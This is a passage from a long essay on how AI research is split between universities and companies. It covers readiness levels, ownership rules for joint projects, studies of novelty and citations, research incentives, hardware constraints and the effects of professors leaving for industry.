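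The team that developed the method used it on a NASA project that identifies meteors in footage from cameras around the world. Shortly before one release, the team was testing a way for the system to learn from ten years of unlabelled recordings. The technique looked promising but was not ready, so they moved that component back to level 7 and released the rest. In an earlier example, a program for positioning solar panels, data from users of the finished system gave the team ideas for new features at level 6 and new research at level 3.

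Lavin and colleagues blame the traditional scale for treating such returns as failures. That is a little unfair to Mankins, who expected upgrades to start again at a lower level, but it does describe funders who pay only for forward movement. Lavin and colleagues draw their evidence from projects that several of them worked on, and they did not compare these with similar projects run differently. They also wrote before ChatGPT and had in mind systems that a single organisation builds for a definite purpose.

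With large models, the return from a high readiness level to a low one often begins in one organisation and ends in another. Physicists have long experience of such returns. Issues in Science and Technology's *RIP* criticises Stokes for keeping the words "basic" and "applied" at all, and proposes a cycle of discovery and invention that researchers can travel in both directions. One of its examples is Klaus von Klitzing, who won the Nobel Prize in 1985 for discovering that voltage rises in even steps under certain conditions. His work relied on an existing type of transistor from the semiconductor industry. An academic who studies how a finished language model stores facts does something similar, using a product at level 9 to make an observation at level 1. Most of the papers that Hao and colleagues classified also begin with a model that somebody has already trained.

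### Evidence, ownership and the next dividing line

The scale is useful because it separates three questions that need different evidence: whether an effect exists, whether it survives in another team's code, and whether it works for paying customers. These questions are separate even when one company settles all of them in a year. Sigmoid attention, one of the changes that Zhao and colleagues tested, was only 2.4 per cent worse than the baseline at predicting text, which might have passed for a success at level 3. But its accuracy on the 12 tests was 16 percentage points lower, so a team that had relied on the first result would have made an expensive mistake.

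Readiness levels can be a sound list of what remains to be shown but a poor way to decide who should do the work or own the result. They don't require the first question to be cheap to answer, or a university to answer it.

Bergemann, Ghili and Mekel-Bobrov (*Position*, May 2026), two Yale academics and a researcher at eBay, propose that joint projects between universities and companies divide ownership at the "pre-training/post-training boundary" rather than by maturity. They use "pre-training" for everything that has not yet learned from the company's private data, so a fully trained language model can count as "pre-training" if all its data were public. The terms are misleading, because developers of language models use "pre-training" for the first stage of training on general text.

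The idea came out of a dispute. In 2024 a university team wanted to build an AI negotiator using millions of bargaining transcripts from an online marketplace. Lawyers exchanged dozens of drafts of the agreement over several months, and an early one gave the company all the results, methods and software. The researchers then joined the negotiation and defined which parts of the project were science. Under the resulting template, the university owns and publishes the architecture, training code, benchmarks and untrained weights. The company owns any weights trained on its data, since an outsider might be able to extract private information from them. Academics may use those weights to run evaluations and publish the findings, but training takes place on the company's computers. The company has 30 days to check a paper for private information and can ask to delay publication by up to 90 days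 if there is something to patent.

This line is independent of the readiness levels. A crude first model at level 3 belongs to the company if it was trained on the transcripts, while an architecture that has run in products for years can stay public. The rule is also easier to check than a level, because records of file transfers show whether trained weights have left the company. The two sides do not have to agree on how mature the technology is, and a component keeps the same owner as it matures. Both sides can work on it together from the start, which avoids the handover that worried Héder.

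So far the support for the template is one contract and an analogy. Bergemann and colleagues point out that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI published the designs of PaLM, AlphaGo and GPT-3 while keeping the weights private, and they infer that the science alone gives no competitive advantage. That may hold for a marketplace whose main asset is its customers' data, but it is harder to believe of the companies that build frontier models, several of which have since stopped disclosing how they train their largest ones. If selective updating halved the cost of a training run, its value would lie in the training code, which the university would publish under the template.

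## Have academics stopped working on early-stage ideas?

Academics have not stopped working on early-stage ideas. They write most AI papers, and in the years up to 2020 their papers covered more topics than companies' papers did and drew on more unusual combinations of sources. It is harder to say whether they do less early-stage research than before, partly because "less" can refer to the number of early-stage papers or to their share of all papers. If a department published 20 machine learning papers in 2010, 10 of them about untested ideas, and 100 in 2024, 30 of them about untested ideas, the number of early-stage papers would have tripled while their share fell from 50 to 30 per cent. The number matters more for judging whether there is a shortage of new ideas, while the share is a better guide to what new students and staff are choosing.

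Aghion and his co-authors argued that universities suit the early stages of research because academics choose their own problems and accept lower pay in return. This argument is weaker if most academics choose problems that companies already work on. Databases of papers don't record readiness levels, so researchers have used substitutes, such as how unusual a paper's sources are or how many topics the field covers.

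### Unusual sources, fewer citations

Liang and colleagues studied papers from AI conferences between 1995 and 2020. They took the conferences from a website that lists submission deadlines, and grouped them into natural language processing, computer vision, machine learning, data mining and robotics. They used the authors' employers to classify each paper as the work of an academic, company or mixed team.

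Their novelty measure, which Brian Uzzi and colleagues published in 2013, scores a paper by the journals and conferences it cites together. A paper with 20 references contains 190 pairs. For each pair of venues, Liang and colleagues counted how often papers cited both, and compared the count with what random citation would produce:

z = (actual count − count expected by chance) ÷ standard deviation of the chance count

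Suppose papers cite two leading machine learning conferences together 5,000 times, when chance would give 2,000 with a standard deviation of 100. Then z is 30, and the pair is ordinary. If they cite one of those conferences with a radiology journal 40 times, when chance would give 100 with a standard deviation of 15, z is −4 and the pair is unusual. A paper's novelty score depends on the most unusual tenth of its pairs. The team reversed the sign so that a higher score means a more novel paper.

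In 2020 the median score of academic teams was 2.8 times the median of company teams. The score only describes what teams cited, so this does not mean that academics had 2.8 times as many new ideas. Liang and colleagues also adjusted for team size, the authors' experience and citation records, the year and the subfield. The table shows how far each group was from the average after these adjustments. The figures in the citation column are converted from logarithms, assuming Liang and colleagues used natural ones.

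| Group | Novelty score | Citations within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Academic teams | +9.5 | −16% |
| Mixed teams | +2.0 | +17% |
| Company teams | −11.5 | +1% |
| Robotics | +24.0 | −9% |
| Machine learning | +9.2 | −5% |
| Data mining | −4.9 | +5% |
| Computer vision | −6.3 | +18% |
| Natural language processing | −22.1 | −7% |

Academic teams led company teams by 21 points, down from 26 before most of the adjustments. The gap between robotics and natural language processing was more than twice as large, at 46 points. A professor who moved from robotics to language would probably score lower even if her ideas were just as new, because the two fields cite differently.

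The measure also fits early-stage research imperfectly. One of the team's examples of a highly unusual paper used neural networks with a built-in estimate of uncertainty to interpret chest X-rays, which combined fields in a new way but relied on existing methods. A paper on selective updating, the doctoral student's hypothetical training method, would cite the usual machine learning conferences and so score as conventional, although the idea is only at level 3.

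Papers from company teams were cited more than those from academic teams. Among papers from 2015, company papers were about 74 per cent more likely to be in the most cited tenth by 2020. If 9 in every 100 academic papers reached that group, nearly 16 in every 100 company papers would. In the adjusted figures, company teams received about 20 per cent more citations on average, a smaller difference on a different measure.

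Company teams also scored 42 per cent higher on average than academic teams on a measure of disruption, which runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores 1 if none of the papers that cite it also cite its references, and −1 if they all do. A team can score well by popularising an idea that others introduced. For example, Google's score goes up if later researchers cite its Transformer paper but not the Montreal paper that introduced attention.

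The widest gap was in models. In a list of 173 notable vision and language models compiled by other researchers, Liang and colleagues counted 25 state-of-the-art models from company teams in 2022 and 2 from academic teams. Around 2012, academics still produced most of the state-of-the-art models. A model could enter the list through 1,000 citations, record performance or wide use in large projects, so the list, like Epoch AI's, mostly measures success towards the mature end of the scale.

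The teams with the most unusual papers receive the fewest citations, which is odd because Uzzi's group had found that novel papers in science as a whole tend to be cited more. Another study found that very novel papers start slowly and then catch up, but in AI the academics' disadvantage did not shrink over time. Liang and colleagues suggest that the field may move so fast that an overlooked paper is obsolete before anyone finds it. Or the paper may influence the field through later papers that receive the citations instead. Counting citations over a short period can also mislead. A count that ended in 2020 would have missed nearly all the interest in the 2015 paper on diffusion models.

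The data on papers end in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. They are good evidence that academics were still trying unusual combinations then, eight years after the Toronto group's success with ImageNet drew companies into the field.

### Has the range of topics narrowed?

If academics had all crowded into the same few subjects, the field as a whole should have become less varied. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) looked for this loss of variety in a public archive of 1.84 million preprints, which are papers posted before or without peer review. The data ran up to August 2020. The team picked out the AI papers by category and vocabulary, then used software to sort the words in their abstracts into topics. They had 557 topics after removing those that were too general or hard to interpret.

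They measured variety in several ways. One index multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them, and adds up the results. Topics are close together if they often appear in the same papers. Suppose a small field has 300 papers, divided equally among vision, language and logic. Vision and language are 0.2 apart, and logic is 0.8 from both:

(1/3 × 1/3 × 0.2) + (1/3 × 1/3 × 0.8) + (1/3 × 1/3 × 0.8) = 0.20

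The field then grows to 3,000 papers, with 45 per cent on vision, 45 per cent on language and 10 per cent on logic. The index falls to about 0.11, although the number of logic papers has tripled from 100 to 300. An index like this can therefore show a field narrowing even as work on its neglected topics grows.

By this index, variety in AI research rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. The timing was somewhat different with a measure that ignores topic size. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with another topic-sorting method, a broader definition of AI, and equal numbers of papers from each year. They usually found a rise again, followed by a plateau or sometimes a decline.

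A plateau is weak evidence that research narrowed, and even weaker evidence that anybody stopped working on early-stage ideas. About 60 per cent of the AI papers in the archive dated from after 2018, so the number of papers on most minority topics was probably still growing. Some topics did make up a shrinking share of the field, such as those linked to symbolic methods, in which programs follow explicit rules of logic.

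The team drew repeated samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015 and found that those with company authors were less varied than the rest on every measure. Company researchers concentrated on subjects such as recommendation systems, advertising and programming for graphics chips. Academics wrote relatively more about medical scans, health care, epidemics, law and ethics.

Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers, adjusting for how much each one published. MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were among the narrowest in their research, along with Google and Microsoft. The margins of error were wide, and the overall difference between companies and universities was often not statistically significant. Still, the comparison suggests that smaller universities outside the United States supply much of the variety. The American departments with the closest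 ties to large companies may be a poor guide to what academics in general are doing.

In the same analysis, organisations appeared to cover more topics over time, even though the field as a whole had stopped becoming more varied. Both can happen at once if, for example, universities with different specialities all start working on language models. Each then covers more topics, but they become more alike.

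Variety and early-stage research only partly overlap. Academics were over-represented in work on particle swarm optimisation, a search method from 1995 modelled on flocks of birds. A paper that applies it to a new problem adds to the variety of AI but doesn't contribute an early-stage idea. Conversely, the Montreal paper on attention introduced an early-stage idea, but topic-sorting software would probably have classified it as another study of machine translation.

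### When academics work with companies

Academics might also take on companies' habits by working with them. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) compared 9,253 papers from Papers with Code, a site that linked AI papers to their software. They covered computer vision, language processing, classifiers (programs that sort examples into categories) and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists). Academics alone wrote about 80 per cent of the papers, mixed teams about 15 per cent and companies alone 5 per cent.

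Academics who worked without companies still covered more topics and combined them in less typical ways. They also relied more on formal publication. About 23 per cent of their papers went from preprint to full publication, compared with 14 per cent for mixed teams and 5 per cent for companies. Academics' software was simpler and usually supplemented the paper, while companies put more effort into making theirs easy for others to use.

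Teams with both academic and company authors resembled companies in their choice of topics and in how they published. Houssard concluded that if academic and industrial research are converging, the convergence is happening through these joint projects, and that academics give up some of their practices in return for resources and attention. Mixed teams did well in both citations and the stars that programmers give to software they like. In this sample, only about one in six papers with an academic author also had a company author.

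The comparison cannot show that company partners change what academics study, because academics who already want to work on companies' problems are the most likely to find company partners. Liang and colleagues also found that, among mixed teams, papers whose last author was an academic were more unusual than those whose last author worked at a company, wherever the first author worked. The last author is usually the senior researcher, so it seems to matter who directs a joint project.

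Houssard's study also has gaps. Its sample excludes papers without code, and therefore most theory, and Houssard did not track academics' topics from year to year. Purely academic papers in the sample received more citations than purely company papers, whereas Liang and colleagues found the reverse in the conference data. Fewer than 500 papers in the sample came from companies alone, and papers with code are not typical of all papers, so the larger conference data set deserves more weight.

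### Since ChatGPT

The paper data from Liang and from Klinger stop in 2020, so they cannot show how much academic work now centres on language models. Hao and colleagues collected more recent papers on foundation models, most of them from academic institutions. But they collected only papers on that subject, so their sample cannot show how many academics were working on something else. To measure the change, somebody would have to classify all academic AI papers the same way before and after 2022.

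In the older figures, language processing had the lowest novelty scores of the five subfields. If academics moved into it in large numbers after 2022, their average score would have fallen even if the quality of their ideas had not changed. The gap between academics and companies could still have widened, because companies have since disclosed less about their largest models.

Several professors have written that universities are losing ground to companies. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026), two academics at the National University of Singapore, argue that universities cannot compete at the technological frontier. They begin with the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which honoured work on protein structures at Google DeepMind. But David Baker of the University of Washington shared that prize for designing new proteins.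 Chesterman and Loy's argument is about who has the data, computing power and staff to build leading models. Even if they are right, academics could still be supplying new principles.

The number of people who could work on early-stage ideas has grown. Robbins observes in *universities would prefer not to* that the increase in new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada between 2022 and 2024 went into academic jobs, and suggests that universities have a substantial reserve of researchers. These researchers are free to work on such ideas, though much about their jobs encourages them to do something else.

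### Why mature topics attract academics

Academics have a reason to work on the dominant technology even if nobody tells them to. Klinger and colleagues cite a 2011 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which researchers choose between improving the dominant technology and keeping an alternative alive. In an example with invented numbers, an improvement to the dominant method is worth 1 to the field, and its author gets full credit at once. An improvement to the alternative would be worth 10 if the field ever had to switch, which has a 20 per cent chance of happening, so its expected value is 2. But by then other people will have improved on it, and its author will get only a quarter of the credit, or 0.5 on average. She therefore works on the dominant method, although the field would gain twice as much on average from the alternative. This is Arrow's problem of capturing the value of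 a discovery, applied to credit instead of profit.

Referees can add to the pressure by asking for tests on large models. The request is reasonable, because Narang and colleagues rebuilt a number of changes to the Transformer and found that most made no real difference outside the settings they were first tested in. But it means that an idea at level 3 needs evidence from level 4 or higher before a conference will publish it.

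The student needs six runs to compare selective updating with ordinary training, using three random starting points for each. On four chips like those in the Tencent study, the six runs would take eight days for the model with 1.2 billion parameters and more than ten weeks for the one with 3 billion. Authors often have only a week or two to answer their referees. The student could avoid the problem by choosing a topic where large-scale evidence takes little computing, such as a new way of prompting a model that is already trained.

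Researchers can still get papers accepted with little computing power, since the median paper in Hao's sample of accepted work reported only four GPUs. But the sample does not include the projects that students never started because they expected a referee to ask for more.

Raffel (2026), in *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, describes the reviewing of machine learning papers as shallow. A thorough referee would reimplement the method, repeat the experiments, check any proofs and search for earlier work, but few have time for even some of this. Most read the paper quickly, accept its claims and rely on what they already know. A referee in a hurry can easily see that one score is higher than another, but needs longer to judge an idea unlike existing ones. This would favour modest improvements to familiar methods, though Raffel does not measure whether it does.

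*The Center of AI Has Moved, Academia Has Not*, a short undated post, makes the complaint more bluntly, blaming a publishing culture in which clever people spend their best hours pleasing referees and polishing benchmark results. The post offers no data. Academics wrote more unusual papers than companies up to 2020, so the culture had not suppressed unusual work altogether by then.

Benchmarks, the standard tests by which researchers compare models, can also discourage academics from working on early-stage ideas. Companies hold most of the records, so an academic who wants a good score has good reason to start from a company's model and adjust it. Companies also choose which scores to publicise when they release a model, and referees may come to expect those tests. But a benchmark can also revive interest in an unfashionable idea, as ImageNet did for neural networks.

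Students' career plans matter because students do much of the work in university laboratories. Most new AI PhDs go to companies, where pay can be very high. Schneier on Security mentions a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher. Miserocchi and colleagues found that acceptance at a leading conference helps people get hired, so students who want a company job have a reason to choose topics that conferences will accept and companies will recognise. Their supervisors may agree, because laboratories that place their graduates well attract better applicants.

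The length of grants is another constraint. A research grant commonly lasts three to five years, and its holder usually needs results to win the next one. Attention was used in a product within that time, but diffusion models and backpropagation took much longer. In a 2017 interview that Klinger and colleagues quote, the AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum took inspiration from the long wait for backpropagation, and guessed that his own work and his students' might need another couple of decades. Few grant applicants could promise results that far ahead. A funder who asks for evidence of progress after two years will tend to receive proposals on topics where progress is likely, even if the call for proposals encourages risk.

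Finished models are also cheap to use, and most of the papers that Hao and colleagues classified began with one. This draws academics towards mature products, though they can still study early-stage questions, since a finished model can reveal a new principle. They are less likely to pursue ideas that would need a different kind of model, because no company has trained one for them to download.

Hardware has a similar influence. Klinger and colleagues borrow the term "hardware lottery" from Sara Hooker, who used it in 2020 for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available machines and software. Neural networks succeeded when researchers found that graphics chips suited them. Those chips are fastest when they apply the same operation to large blocks of numbers, so selective updating might halve the arithmetic but save much less than half the time. A referee would see a disappointing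 result, although the idea might do well on another kind of chip.

### The mediocre paper

Raffel's account of a typical project explains why these pressures are hard to resist. An outstanding paper takes ingenuity, effort and luck, and most projects produce promising but not groundbreaking results. A researcher who has spent a year on a project understandably wants to publish something, and Raffel writes that academics have mostly used their skills to produce mediocre papers with a decent chance of acceptance. With a year of work at stake, a topic that guarantees at least a modest paper looks safer than one that may yield nothing.

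Programs that write and run code could reduce the time researchers risk on an early-stage idea. Raffel, a machine learning professor, described a set of experiments that would have taken him or a student a day or two. A Google model, Gemini Flash 3, wrote the scripts, fixed the errors and started the runs in 15 minutes, for less than a dollar. If trying a risky idea takes a few weeks instead of a year, a student can drop it when it fails. Raffel hopes researchers will then hold out for bigger contributions.

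He also describes a worse outcome, in which people use the same tools to mass-produce mediocre papers. Prospective students have already sent him drafts whose idea, code and text he suspects came from a language model. He expects conferences to be overloaded within a year or two. The outcome will depend on what hiring committees and funders reward. If they count papers, easier experiments will mean more papers on safe topics. The tools save labour but not compute, so they help least with ideas that need long training runs.

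According to The Information, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton said at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul that he expects researchers to spend more time on hypotheses and ideas and less on running experiments, which AI can handle. That change would favour early-stage work. The same article reported that AI companies were hiring many professors away, and some of the people with the best ideas may be among them. A month later, MIT Technology Review covered the professors' situation in The Algorithm's *AI professors are negotiating the new realities of academic research* (2026).

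### Small-scale work and theory

Incentives influence what academics work on but do not determine it, and a good deal of small-scale work continues. Even among the foundation model papers in Hao's sample, few dealt with pre-training, and many of the others described projects that a university laboratory could afford.

Theory is easy to overlook because Epoch AI's list and Houssard's sample both leave out most of it. Liang and colleagues did cover two conferences on the mathematical theory of learning. Both conferences belong to the machine learning group, which had above-average novelty scores, but the figures don't separate them from the group's much larger general conferences.

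Liang and colleagues reject the advice that students should abandon the problems companies study, but urge them to put more effort into novel work. Students might hesitate because, in their data, academic teams wrote the most unusual papers and received the fewest citations. An academic with a permanent post can ignore citations more easily than a student can.

Averages can also miss a small group. An index built from tens of thousands of papers would barely change if the handful of researchers who kept neural network research going had all given up.

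## What happens to later progress if early-stage work dries up?

Very little would change for several years, because ideas take time to reach use and companies would keep launching products that grew out of earlier research. The shortage would appear only once they had used up the ideas already in the research pipeline, which is research policymakers' term for the flow from first discovery to use.

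### A pipeline with an eight-year delay

In a toy example with invented numbers, researchers in a field start 100 new ideas every year. One in 20 reaches use, exactly eight years later, so five ideas reach use each year. At the start of year 1, the researchers cut back to 50 new ideas a year. Five ideas a year still reach use through year 8, because they all date from before the cut. From year 9, the average falls to 2.5 a year.

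A funder who watches only the results sees nothing wrong until year 9. If the funder then needs until year 12 to get researchers back to 100 new ideas a year, the benefit takes another eight years to appear.

| Years | New ideas started each year | Ideas reaching use each year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 100 | 5 |
| 1 to 8 | 50 | 5 |
| 9 to 11 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 12 to 19 | 100 | 2.5 |
| From 20 | 100 | 5 |

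The field ends up 27 or 28 useful ideas short, although the funder acted within three years of the first sign of trouble. Acting sooner would have been hard to justify, because one poor year is weak evidence of a decline. If researchers try 100 ideas a year, each with a one in 20 chance of success, two or fewer will succeed in about 12 per cent of years through bad luck alone.

Rapid progress in years 1 to 8 is no evidence that researchers are still starting enough new ideas. Progress could even speed up in those years if companies got better at developing old ideas.

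Real delays vary. Attention took two years to reach a product, and diffusion models took seven. If half the successful ideas took four years and the other half took twelve, the number reaching use would fall to 3.75 in year 5 and to 2.5 in year 13. The funder would see a decline earlier, but the first drop would be smaller.

The example also treats all ideas as equally promising. If the researchers dropped the weaker half of their ideas, and that half contained only one of the five successes, four ideas would still reach use. Nobody has shown that early-stage work in machine learning has fallen, let alone halved. The example shows only what would happen if it halved, and how long the damage could go unnoticed.

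### What companies take from universities

Large American companies offer a partial test, because many have withdrawn from early research since about 1980. Universities expanded over the same period. Between 1981 and 2016, their scientific publications rose by about 75 per cent, the number of science PhDs more than doubled, and their patents rose 25-fold from a small base, according to *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023).

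In *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (2019), Arora, Belenzon and colleagues argued that this arrangement may have produced more science but slowed its conversion into products, at least for a time. Universities seldom produce knowledge in a form that companies can use directly. The old corporate laboratories combined many disciplines on a large scale, and neither small firms nor universities' technology transfer offices could fully replace them.

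In the toy example, slower conversion does less harm than a shortage of ideas. If the delay grows gradually from eight years to ten over a decade, the 50 successful ideas from that decade arrive over 12 years, at about 4.2 a year instead of 5. The rate returns to 5 once the delay stops growing, but a shortage of ideas keeps the rate down for as long as the shortage lasts.

Companies had a reason to withdraw. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, examined 800,000 papers that companies published between 1980 and 2015, along with the patents that cited them. Companies did more research when they used it in their own inventions and less when their rivals used it. Arrow's argument about capturing the value of a discovery predicts the same pattern.

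Artificial intelligence is an exception to the retreat, as the 2023 study acknowledges, and companies have filled gaps before. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) reports that large firms near the technological frontier were especially likely to invest in sciences where American universities lagged.

The 2023 study also examined what companies get from university science. A simple comparison would mislead, because an exciting discovery can prompt universities and companies to do more research at the same time. The team therefore used changes in university science that came from politics rather than scientific opportunity. Congressional subcommittees decide the research budgets of federal agencies, and a subcommittee's political make-up affects how much an agency receives. Because agencies fund different sciences and companies draw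 on different sciences, a political change on one subcommittee increases the science relevant to some companies more than to others.

The study covered listed American companies with research spending and at least one patent between 1980 and 2015. The table shows how a company changed when the university output relevant to its work rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation.

| What rose | Company's patents | Company's papers | Scientists employed |
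|---|---|---|---|
| PhD dissertations | +53% | +22% | +9% |
| University patents | −51% | −33% | −8% |
| University papers | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

Arora and colleagues suggest that university patents reduce companies' research because start-ups use them to compete with established firms. Academic papers had some effect in the life sciences but hardly any elsewhere. The version accepted by *Management Science*, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, also attributes most of the influence to PhD graduates and university patents.

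Marginal Revolution's *Is Science a Public Good?* (2024) compares the finding to a cookbook. The chef Thomas Keller published the recipes of his restaurant, the French Laundry, but the restaurant stayed in business because diners could not get the cooks' skill from the book.

These results suggest that having fewer papers would make little difference to established companies, but having fewer trained researchers would hurt them. The two declines are hard to separate, since doctoral students learn to do research by working on unproven ideas. A company might gain more from hiring the doctoral student who invented selective updating than from the student's paper.

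The political method gives better evidence of cause than a plain correlation, provided that a change on a subcommittee affects companies only through science. That may not always hold, because the same politicians may also change taxes or regulations. The study pools all industries and leaves out unlisted companies, including most start-ups. The effect of a discovery that takes 26 years to reach a product, as backpropagation did, would also be hard to detect in 35 years of data.

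### Ideas that wait for the right machine

Some ideas go unused because they don't suit the hardware available at the time. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, considers the long wait before neural networks came into use the clearest case.

The obstacle was the ordinary processor, which can carry out almost any sequence of instructions but exchanges data with its memory through a single channel. Training a network requires huge numbers of similar multiplications, which soon fill that channel. Researchers had argued since the early 1980s for machines that do many operations at once. But most of the special machines that engineers built in that decade, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, were better suited to programs that follow logical rules, as were the popular AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog. Graphics chips solved the problem by accident. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000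 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team did it with two cores and four graphics chips.

Hooker warned that specialised chips would make unusual ideas more expensive to pursue. One example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design that tries to track how the parts of an object fit together. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for the usual kind of network. A new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years to develop, and it paid off only if people used it for more than three years. Chip makers therefore designed for methods that already had customers, which made it hard for a new method without a suitable chip to win any.

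*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for Transformers could lead researchers to neglect models that generate text by diffusion, even if those models would be better in the long run.

Researchers do have some influence over chip makers, however. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for machines that are not yet widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build them. The student could write a version of selective updating for chips that skip unnecessary arithmetic, the first of which were on sale by 2020.

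Hooker's argument concerns machine learning directly, but its evidence is historical rather than measured. She admitted that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Neural networks are a visible example of an idea held back by hardware because they eventually succeeded. Nobody can list the ideas that never succeeded because the hardware was unsuitable, or distinguish them from bad ideas, and capsule networks could belong to either group.

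Neural networks survived the wait because a handful of people kept working on them. Most medical researchers, by contrast, gave up on phage therapy, which uses viruses that attack bacteria to treat infections. Henley (2026), in *Dear researchers*, recounts that it was popular in the early 1900s, but that researchers moved to antibiotics after the discovery of penicillin in 1928 and had mostly abandoned phages by the 1950s. Interest returned in the 2000s, when more bacteria had become resistant to antibiotics.

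The gap lasted about half a century. This is a single case from outside machine learning, and it cannot show what research in the missing decades would have produced. Antibiotics worked so well that most researchers were probably right to move to them at the time. The harm of having almost nobody still working on the earlier approach became clear only when antibiotics began to fail. The revival also shows that researchers can return to an abandoned idea. In the toy example, 95 ideas a year go unused, so after 20 years the field has 1,900 to go back to, and a few may suit new circumstances.

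Henley fears that software engineering is making a similar move towards AI. About a third of the research papers and two-thirds of the industry papers at its main conference in 2025 involved AI, which was not among the field's ten most popular topics in a study covering 1992 to 2016. But the conference figures do not support Henley's remark that virtually every researcher is focused on AI, since about two-thirds of the research papers were on other topics. Henley also thinks the reliability of cloud computing has suffered from neglect, and mentions an Amazon outage that cost businesses an estimated $581 million in 15 hours.

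### The same discovery, made twice

A discovery is of little use if the people who could apply it don't notice it. Inventors might pay less attention to academic papers simply because academics study less practical questions. To control for this, Bikard (2018), in *Made in Academia*, looked for cases in which a university team and a company team made essentially the same discovery at about the same time.

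Scientists who think that two teams deserve equal credit for a discovery tend to cite their papers side by side. Bikard therefore searched the references of 42,106 articles in 15 leading journals for papers that were almost always cited together. He found 39 discoveries, reported in a total of 90 papers, with at least one academic paper and one company paper for each discovery. Papers on the same discovery came out 2.2 months apart on average. He then examined 479 patents that cited at least one of the papers.

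One of the discoveries was a mutation that explained why certain diabetic mice become obese. Millennium Pharmaceuticals and Rockefeller University both published it. When a San Diego company later patented a method for treating obesity and other diseases, it cited Millennium's paper but not Rockefeller's.

In about 43 per cent of the possible citations, the inventors cited every version. In the other 57 per cent, they were twice as likely to cite the company's paper as the academic one. If there was one paper of each kind, the company's paper was cited in 43 + 38 = 81 per cent of cases and the academic paper in 43 + 19 = 62 per cent, a rate 23 per cent lower.

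The gap remained when Bikard left out inventors who had written papers with any of the scientists, and when he looked only at the most prestigious universities. It also held for academic inventors, though the evidence was weaker. The gap seemed to shrink as discoveries aged, perhaps because inventors no longer needed to judge them by their origin. In interviews, scientists at companies told him they doubted they could reproduce academic results.

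The papers in each pair have nearly the same content, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of a paper's origin. But the comparison isn't an experiment, and the academic papers were somewhat more detailed than the companies' versions. It also doesn't show that inventors are wrong to be sceptical of academic research. Two studies that Bikard cites put the share of academic findings that other scientists could reproduce at 49 per cent and 11 per cent.

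Almost all the discoveries came from the life sciences, so the 23 per cent figure may not apply to machine learning. Machine learning researchers can often download the code and test a method in an afternoon, which should make them rely less on who published it. If the discount applied to use as well as to citations, the toy example's rate of 1 in 20 would fall to about 1 in 26 for academic ideas, and the field would lose one useful idea a year even with no cut in research.

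Location also affects what companies notice. Bikard and Marx (2019), in *Bridging Academia and Industry*, found that firms pay disproportionate attention to academic work from places where many companies do research. Discoveries from those places are better and more applied on average, but the pattern also appeared in a set of 147 discoveries that separate teams made at about the same time. Klinger and his colleagues found that smaller universities outside the United States seem to supply much of the variety in AI research. Companies could therefore overlook many unusual ideas even while academics keep producing them.

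### When the teachers leave

If trained people are the main thing companies get from universities, losing the professors who train them could do more damage than losing papers. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, found 211 AI professors at North American universities who left for industry, fully or partly, between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 joined companies and 62 founded start-ups. Departures rose from one in 2004 to 40 in both 2017 and 2018.

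They then followed 504 AI start-up founders who had graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018. For each university, they compared the share of AI professors who left each year with the number of founders among later graduates. They adjusted for lasting differences between universities and for changes that affected all of them in a given year.

A rise of one standard deviation, or 2 percentage points, in the yearly departure rate of tenured professors (those with permanent posts) was associated with about 5 per cent fewer founders. The average university had seven AI professors, so losing one tenured professor over six years would mean a yearly rate of 2.4 per cent, slightly more than one standard deviation. The founders who did emerge raised about 20 per cent less early funding, or $1.66 million less on average.

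Departures had the clearest effect on the number of founders when they came four to six years before a student graduated, which in most cases meant the professor had left before the student arrived. Departures in the last three years before graduation had no significant effect. The drop in founders was largest after the departure of professors who worked on deep learning, and among master's and doctoral students. Gofman and Jin concluded that students learned less about AI when the leading experts had gone.

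Professors choose when to leave, so the comparison could reflect some other change at the same universities. The authors tested several possibilities:

- A general decline at the university should also have reduced other information technology start-ups, but their number did not change.
- If the best students had gone elsewhere, fewer winners of prestigious AI fellowships would have enrolled, but their number held steady too.
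- Professors might have hired away the would-be founders, but the money raised by professors' own start-ups had no effect on how many start-ups students founded.

This is good evidence about AI itself, but it is an association, which is weaker than an experiment even after many checks. It measures start-ups rather than research, and covers only the universities' losses. Start-ups founded by professors raised an average of $23 million in less than two years, so the professors' departures may have produced gains elsewhere that offset part of the loss.

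The delay is about as long as the one in the toy example. A student who graduates four to six years after a professor leaves typically founds a company more than two years after graduating and raises money almost a year after that, seven to nine years after the departure. Most of the students who arrived after the departures of 2017 and 2018, the biggest wave, had not yet graduated when the study's sample ended in 2018, so the estimates don't include the effect of that wave.

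### Who studies the products

Universities also examine technology that companies have already released, and the faults they find can lead to new research. If there are too few independent researchers, some of those faults could go undiscovered. Chandar and Frazier (2026), who both work at universities and have watched colleagues leave, warn in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that as professors and students move to AI companies, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build.

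*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares what companies and universities study, using papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It divides the credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

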